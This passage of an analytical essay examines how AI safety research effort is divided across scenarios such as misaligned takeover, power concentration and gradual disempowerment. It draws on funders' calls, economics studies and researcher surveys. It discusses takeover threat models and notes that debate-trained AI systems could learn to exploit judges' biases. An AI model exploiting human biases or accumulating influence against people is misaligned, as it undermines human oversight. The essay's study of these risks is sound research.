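This argument allows for some loss of human influence. Suppose people own 99% of all resources and a hostile AI owns 1%, but people invest only a tenth of their resources in shaping the future, while the AI invests everything. The AI then has about 9% of the influence over the future, which is much more than its share of resources, but people still have the rest.

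One author conceded that the paper hadn't directly addressed this objection, and that solving alignment might be enough. The authors' replies partly repeat Kulveit's point that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and direct the most capable AI. The authors also expect anyone who stops to consult people to fall behind competitors. For example, a firm that spends a day on a real meeting would lose ground to one that uses AI to simulate the meeting in seconds.

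Ownership may also protect people less than the objection assumes. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also human owners, so the example doesn't show that owners as a whole can lose out to AI.

The dispute is largely about whether keeping people in charge costs firms something once or every year. As an illustration, suppose half of all capital belongs to firms that keep people in charge and half to firms that don't, with both halves growing by 10% a year. If the first group loses a fifth of its capital once, its share falls from 50% to 44% and stays there. If human control instead reduces its growth to 8% a year, its share falls to 29% after 50 years and 14% after a century. The critic expects something like the first case and the paper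 predicts something like the second, but nobody has measured the cost of human oversight well enough to say which is right.

Some people would also dispute that disempowerment has to be a catastrophe. The same critic said that feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's GDP today, so a few owners of a much richer economy could easily afford to keep everybody alive, but didn't expect most people to find this reassuring. 80,000 Hours allows for futures in which people live happily under benevolent AI, or eventually choose to leave the world to AI successors they consider worthy. It worries that people will instead give up control without meaning to, in a way that few of them would endorse.

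### How many economists work on this?

In February 2025, Kulveit guessed in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously. Since then, the economics of advanced AI in general has grown quickly. The sixteen NBER studies have 33 authors, and 18 other people wrote comments on them. The second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, published in December 2025, has 21 more essays on the subject (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek helped edit both collections. People close to the disempowerment paper have also run at least two workshops on the world after artificial general intelligence. At one of them, Korinek gave a lecture that was also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

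Most of the NBER studies are about something other than human influence. The table below groups the studies by main subject, though several could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Growth, innovation, firms, science and measurement | 5 |
| Jobs, wages and what people do without work | 3 |
| Competition, markets and information | 3 |
| Who or what makes economic decisions | 2 |
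| How AI can help individuals choose | 1 |
| Public finance | 1 |
| How much to spend on reducing existential risk | 1 |

Two studies are about decisions, Hadfield and Koh's and one by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. Economists have long argued that central planners fail because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could collect and process enough of that knowledge to make centralised decisions more efficient than markets. Who controls the AI would then be a major political question.

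A generous count would add the three studies on competition, markets and information, the one on individual choice and the one on public finance. That would raise the number of studies related to human influence from two to seven of the sixteen, or from 12% to 44%. Even the study of measurement, by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, is mainly about how statistics can capture the benefits of AI, such as free digital services. It could help governments notice growth they now miss, but they still wouldn't know whether people had any say over that growth.

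*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) has a similar balance, with decision-making power as one of its nine challenges. Economists have surely written relevant models that the NBER book doesn't include, but its editors chose broad coverage, so it is a reasonable guide to what economists currently find interesting.

These numbers are small compared with the effort gap. Even if all 33 authors worked full time on slow structural failure, they would supply only about a quarter of the roughly 140 extra people needed there under the narrow version of the assignment table, and the overall gap would fall from 0.41 to 0.39. Most of them have other research interests, and only four wrote the two studies that deal most directly with who decides.

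Kulveit hasn't changed his estimate much. In *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, from February 2026, he wishes for "more than 5-10 economists" who work seriously on the world after artificial general intelligence. The NBER book alone has more authors than that, so he evidently uses a stricter standard. He wants economists to state whether the AI systems in their models are agents, whether they own capital and consume, and what kind of government enforces property rights. Most models assume that property is secure, which leaves out the possibility that people can no longer defend what they own.

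He also criticises the common argument that people will always have work because AI, even if it is better at everything, will do what it is best at and leave the rest to them. This works when AI is scarce, but if a company can start another copy for ten cents an hour (an assumed figure), it has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. Restrepo's result that wages approach the cost of computing power follows similar logic, so at least some economists have already taken this point into account.

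Journals may be slowing the field down. An economist who commented on *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* called publishing papers on transformative AI "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and editors avoid risks. Papers that make small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of their argument about economies, states and cultures at a machine-learning conference.

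## Was the division of labour chosen, or did it arise by accident?

If someone chose the present division of labour after considering all the scenarios, they may have had reasons that the effort gap doesn't capture, such as judging that some scenarios are easier to prevent. Critics would have to address those reasons before asking researchers to change what they work on. If the division arose by accident, there are no such reasons, and the gap is more likely to be a mistake.

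There are three possibilities:

- **Chosen.** Someone with influence over people or money set the split with the range of scenarios in view.
- **Accidental.** The split is a by-product of who founded the field, what funders paid for and which careers were open.
- **Unplanned but useful.** Nobody set the split, but people went where their skills were worth most, and between them they cover the ground.

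If the division of labour was chosen deliberately, there should be written reasons for it, including reasons for what was left out. Effort should shift after beliefs change if the division reflects what people believe, or when funding and jobs change if it depends on those. If the disciplines together cover the relevant scenarios, people in each one should be able to say who handles the scenarios they leave out.

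The answer may be different for the division of labour between disciplines than for the division between scenarios. A funder can decide to have a governance programme without deciding how many people should work on power concentration.

### What founders and funders wrote down

Allan Dafoe made the clearest early choice to divide the work in 2018, when he published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda described governance as a field separate from technical safety. Technical researchers would study how to build AI, while governance researchers would study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. The dangers he listed included lost jobs, inequality, stronger totalitarian states, instability between major powers and a race in which developers sacrifice safety.

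So the person who did most to found the discipline considered structural scenarios from the start. But later researchers could take up the parts of the agenda that funders and governments wanted and leave the rest, and few organisations today focus mainly on the parts about work and inequality.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also keeps the disciplines apart on purpose. ResearchConnect's grant listing, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, divides the funder's AI work into technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity building. Each has had its own application route. Coefficient Giving put adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models and model transparency at the top of its technical call. According to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, the capacity-building money is for projects that help society deal with the challenges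 and opportunities of advanced AI.

The governance call, which closed in January 2026, shows what the funder understood governance to include. Coefficient Giving asked for proposals in six areas:

- technical AI governance, such as compute governance, model evaluations and security for model weights
- government policy proposals, in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- policies for leading AI companies, such as incident reporting and outside audits
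- international governance and cooperation between major states
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, including research on threat models and on how soon advanced AI will arrive

None of the funder's six listed subjects mentions economics, public finance or institutions for a world in which AI does most of the work. The funder's examples of catastrophe were deliberate misuse and the loss of control over autonomous systems. An economist could still have applied. A project on gradual disempowerment might have counted as research on threat models, and the funder was willing to consider "exceptional proposals" on other subjects if they were relevant to catastrophic risk. But it told applicants that it would be less enthusiastic about subjects it hadn't listed.

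Some of the selection criteria also worked against new subjects. The funder preferred researchers with a strong record who worked at or with an established institution, and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. These are sensible ways to avoid wasting money, but hardly anyone has a record in the economics of human disempowerment, and no established institution specialises in it. Applicants without a record could still get funding if their project was especially promising and well defined.

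Coefficient Giving explained why it restricted the call to catastrophic risks, but not why it left economics off the list. Leaving it out looks more like an oversight than a decision, although funders rarely explain every omission, and its staff may have discussed this one privately.

The funder's reason for closing the call is better evidence of deliberate choice. It had hoped to accept applications indefinitely, but decided that more of its staff should spend their time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". That requires comparing existing work with the work the world needs, which is how someone would choose a division of labour. The announcement doesn't specify the gaps.

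Coefficient Giving funds some work on how AI will affect ordinary people's lives through a separate programme. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on health and wellbeing as AI advances, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries. A study of how automation affects incomes in a poor country might fit there, but research on whether citizens can keep control of a government that no longer needs them probably belongs in the governance programme, whose call didn't mention the topic.

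EA Funds, a much smaller funder, names this subject explicitly. In 2026 it closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will concentrate on technical safety and AI governance, "including post-AGI governance", meaning governance after artificial general intelligence arrives. It starts with about $1 million, enough for roughly seven grants of $150,000, and hopes to raise much more.

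EA Funds also says it will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, because it sees fewer opportunities in those areas and its staff have limited expertise in them. That limited expertise is partly an accident of whom it has hired, so even an explicit choice can depend on circumstances that nobody chose with the scenarios in mind.

The two funders are moving in opposite directions. Coefficient Giving has given up its open governance call to look for gaps itself. EA Funds argues that a funder who starts from its own view of what should exist will find only ideas it already knows, and that open applications turn up projects nobody thought to request. Its method leaves much of the division of labour unplanned. Open applications should work well for subjects that funders overlook but researchers care about. They will do less for subjects in which few people would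 think of applying, which seems to be true of the economics of disempowerment.

The small workforce on power concentration may also be partly intentional, at least at first. Hadshar thinks that for now most people should bear the subject in mind rather than work on it directly, because it is new and badly executed plans could backfire. She also thinks it deserves much more effort than it gets, and that people who are well placed to help probably should. But she first published her profile of the subject in April 2025, so her advice can't explain why so few people had worked on it before then.

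### What social scientists were invited to do

Safety researchers asked other disciplines for help early on. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made the best-known appeal in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that training AI to do what people want requires research on people, because human answers to questions about values contain mistakes and biases.

Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the more truthful and useful side. The hope is that honest arguments are easier to defend, but this depends on the judge. If judges correct their biases when a debater points them out, debate can lead them to better answers than they would have reached alone. If judges like having their biases confirmed, the systems learn to exploit those biases.

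Language models in 2019 were too weak for a realistic test, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Designing such experiments takes skills that most machine-learning researchers don't have. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for the work.

They welcomed economists, political scientists and lawyers as well as psychologists, but only to help with alignment. They explained clearly in writing why their scope was narrow. They dealt mainly with one person's values because the problem is already hard for one person, though they said that groups also matter. But an economist who accepted the invitation would have studied how people judge arguments, not who pays for the state when labour income disappears.

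Even these jobs were scarce. A computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking for ways to contribute estimated that perhaps zero to two opened each year, for people with a doctorate, programming skills and experience running experiments on people. An applicant for one of them, at DeepMind, said the early stages of hiring tested coding and knowledge of neural networks but not research with human subjects. Many readers had taken the title of the 2019 article as an invitation to social scientists in general.

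The cognitive scientist suggested that other social scientists consider policy, operations or recruiting people to the field, even if they had to stop using their training. That may be good advice for someone who needs a job, but the field can attract social scientists this way and still get little social science, because a sociologist who runs an AI safety fellowship is no longer doing sociology.

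### How origins, careers and grants shaped the work

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they are now useful mainly as history. The interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it had been too insular, for example in its relations with academia, AI ethics or the social sciences. Three said it had underestimated public outreach and policy.

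According to these three, most people in the field considered governance a dead end for years. They expected to have to solve the technical problem themselves and then hope that whoever built advanced AI would use the solution. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to distrust of governments, little faith in coordination and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore suspected motivated reasoning, with people deciding that work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world.

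If people avoided policy because they thought governments wouldn't act, they made a choice based on tractability, even if they were wrong, but if they just preferred mathematics, the division of labour was a by-product of their tastes. We can't tell from interviews which explanation is right, since people often don't know their own motives and these interviewees were mostly describing other people's. The sample was also small and included nobody from MIRI, an organisation that several interviewees criticised.

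A related motive, according to another AI researcher, is that people who do technical work want to find a subject that is certain to help humanity, so that they don't have to think about companies or geopolitics. The researcher thinks no such subject exists, since people can misuse even advances in alignment. Anyone who believes they have found such a subject has little reason to ask what their work leaves out.

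Four of the 17 interviewees thought people in the field didn't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Bernardi pointed out that the movement had become a major voice in AI policy, so a mistake by those few could now affect policy as well. Richard Ngo complained that the field favoured people already concerned about AI risk when it gave out jobs and grants. If he is right, governance researchers would tend to worry about the same scenarios as technical researchers, because the same people selected both.

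Evan Hubinger's account of MIRI's early work better fits the idea of useful sorting. Other interviewees criticised that work as too theoretical, but he replied that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was empirical once such models existed. People changed their methods when better ones became available. But they mostly kept working on misaligned AI, so this explains how they studied that scenario, not why they chose it.

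Kulveit puts more weight on institutions. He argues that the leading AI companies grew out of worries about power and the technical dangers of artificial general intelligence, and made their plans when influence over the technology seemed to be enough. The companies may have little influence over gradual disempowerment, so it isn't in their interest for their researchers to take the argument too seriously. His example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It covers future progress in biology in detail but says little about how to organise the economy, except that society will need to discuss it.

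Kulveit says that careers, research money and professional networks outside the companies have grown up around certain ways of thinking about AI risk. Work on gradual disempowerment needs different expertise from what people have spent years acquiring. It is also hard to persuade a grant panel to fund a project that covers economics, politics and culture.

Kulveit calls this a subjective account and admits he doesn't really know what is going on. He is also explaining why people resist his own argument, and some of them may find it weak. Amodei may have been vague about the economy because nobody has a good plan for it.

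A survey of researchers provides more systematic evidence on such obstacles, although it covered methods rather than scenarios. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 to find out why researchers in AI safety and ethics do so little research with human participants. They recruited most participants through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The survey sample included 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 who work on normative questions.

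Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4. These are some of the averages:

| Obstacle to research with people | Everyone | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
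| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Studies of how people interact with AI can cost far more than computational work. One researcher interviewed had designed such a study for about $300,000 and had to drop it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. With a difference that large, researchers will do more computational work even if everyone agrees that the human study would teach them more.

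Supervisors and colleagues can also influence what researchers work on. One doctoral student's adviser cared mainly about better benchmark scores, so the student planned to include social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student feared that colleagues would stop seeing her as a theorist if she did studies with people.

Supervisors can preserve a split long after beliefs have changed. For example, if 90 of a field's 100 people work on takeover and each of the 100 trains one newcomer in their own subject, the field doubles in size and 90% still work on takeover, whatever the newcomers believe. If half of the newcomers worked on other scenarios instead, the share working on takeover would fall to 70% after one doubling and 60% after two. A field that grows as fast as AI safety can therefore correct an accidental split quite quickly, but only if someone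 can train newcomers in the neglected subjects.

The low ratings for career and publication effects count somewhat against Kulveit's explanation. But the survey would have missed anyone whom career worries had kept out of the field. Kulveit criticises AI companies most sharply, whereas about 71% of the respondents worked in universities, and Bo and colleagues say their sample under-represented company staff. They also think that the people most sceptical of research with human participants were less likely to take part.

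Respondents from different disciplines gave similar severity ratings to four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills, but they differed more in their methods. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studies with people than researchers on AI in society did, and they collaborated across disciplines the least. This suggests that people choose research partly by the methods they know, which could produce either an accidental or a useful division of labour.

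### Has effort followed belief?

McAleese estimates that the non-technical share of the field rose from 25% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, though the true rise was probably smaller. A rise is roughly what we would expect if people had noticed that much of the risk lay outside misaligned takeover and changed their work accordingly. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had already lowered their estimates for "Superintelligence".

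But government demand also rose in those years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and *Big Picture AI Safety* describes a rush of interest from policymakers afterwards. Governments then set up the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office. McAleese estimates that non-technical FTE grew by roughly 400 between 2022 and 2025, and these three bodies account for 85 of that, or about a fifth. Governments presumably also caused some of the remaining growth indirectly, because officials who had to write rules for AI wanted advice from think tanks.

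If beliefs about scenarios had driven the growth, groups working on power concentration and slow structural failure should have grown along with the rest. If governments had driven it, most of the growth should have been in testing, standards and policy advice. The second explanation fits better, since many of the largest non-technical organisations do that kind of work and the groups that clearly work on structural problems are tiny.

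Government demand doesn't necessarily make the growth in policy work accidental. When ministers start asking for advice, policy work becomes more tractable, and people who move into it for that reason are responding sensibly. The growth is therefore consistent with both accident and people moving to where they are more useful. It is weak evidence that anyone changed the division of labour because of their beliefs about scenarios.

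There are more recent signs of a change of mind. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post introducing her profile, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that power concentration seemed at least as great a risk as AI takeover. The effective altruism and AI safety communities had historically focused more on misalignment, and the grantmaker wrote, "I'm not sure if that choice has held up."

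The grantmaker hoped that by 2027 ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration, but expected the first 50 to find the work hard because much of it would be clarifying and defining the problem. In the same comment, the grantmaker invited people with plans in the area to apply to the grantmaking team for money to change careers.

This was one person's comment, not the funder's policy. The commenter calls the old focus a "choice" but doesn't say who made it or why. But the commenter's team can pay people to switch, so a change in belief there could affect careers fairly directly.

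The largest grants that Coefficient Giving has announced so far in 2026 go mostly to technical work. Career grants are too small to appear among them, so effort could be shifting in ways these grants don't reveal. The Transformative AI Fund may soon offer a better, small-scale test. EA Funds plans to start publishing quarterly reports before the end of 2026 that break down its grants by cause area. If the categories are fine enough, the reports will show how much governance money funds work on institutions after artificial general intelligence.

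### Who handles what each discipline leaves out?

Alignment researchers can usually say who should deal with the political side of AI, because AI governance is now a discipline of its own. Governance researchers would find it harder to say who handles the scenarios they leave out.

For power concentration, they could name a few groups. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, plus some scattered work elsewhere. The writer has a connection to EuroSafeAI and thinks far too few people are working on the problem.

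In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar distinguishes deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the incentives described in *The Intelligence Curse*, and says that people often work on measures that help with only one of them. That would be fine if all three were similarly important and each had enough people, but she knows of no good analysis of how they compare.

She found even less research on how AI could erode people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. She thinks this erosion may become irreversible early, because people who can't tell what is going on will probably lose every other contest too. She hoped she had missed some existing research, but thought it more likely that there wasn't much.

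Being able to name someone else to do the job isn't enough, because the people named also have to accept it without passing it on. Kulveit complains that people expect each social system to rescue the others, and says this is especially true of specialists in one system. Their tools work well for that system, but rest on assumptions that gradual disempowerment may undermine.

| Where people work | What they leave to others | Whom or what they count on | Does that cover it? |
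|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Who controls an aligned system | Governance researchers, or later AI systems | Partly, since much governance work concerns how companies develop and test AI |
| AI governance | Power concentration | A few specialised groups | Yes, but with only a few dozen people |
| Economics of automation | Support for people without work | The state | Only while the state still responds to citizens |
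| Study of government | Why rulers should go on serving people | Democratic institutions and culture | Only if those still depend on people |
| Study of culture | Ideas that spread between AI systems and harm people | Markets or regulation | No, it leads back to the economy and the state |

The top row comes closest to a useful division of labour that arose by accident. The two disciplines complement each other on takeover and some kinds of misuse, whether or not anyone planned it. In the bottom three rows, which come from Kulveit's argument, each discipline treats the problem as the other's responsibility.

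Dafoe and later funders deliberately made governance a separate field, but nobody seems to have published a decision to put most technical work on takeover and almost nothing on slow structural failure. The founders' interests, the cost of different methods and the supply of mentors explain that pattern better than a deliberate choice does, although early doubts about policy may have been a considered judgement. Part of the imbalance could still be a useful division of labour if takeover is much more tractable, but researchers would have had to compare the scenarios to know that.

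Hardly anyone is responsible for making that comparison. Dafoe's agenda was broad enough to include it, and Coefficient Giving's governance call could have covered it under strategic analysis. But a researcher comparing work on alignment, coups and the economics of disempowerment would need to know something about all three. They would also have to persuade a grant panel to fund a comparison that might show the panel's other grants should have gone elsewhere.
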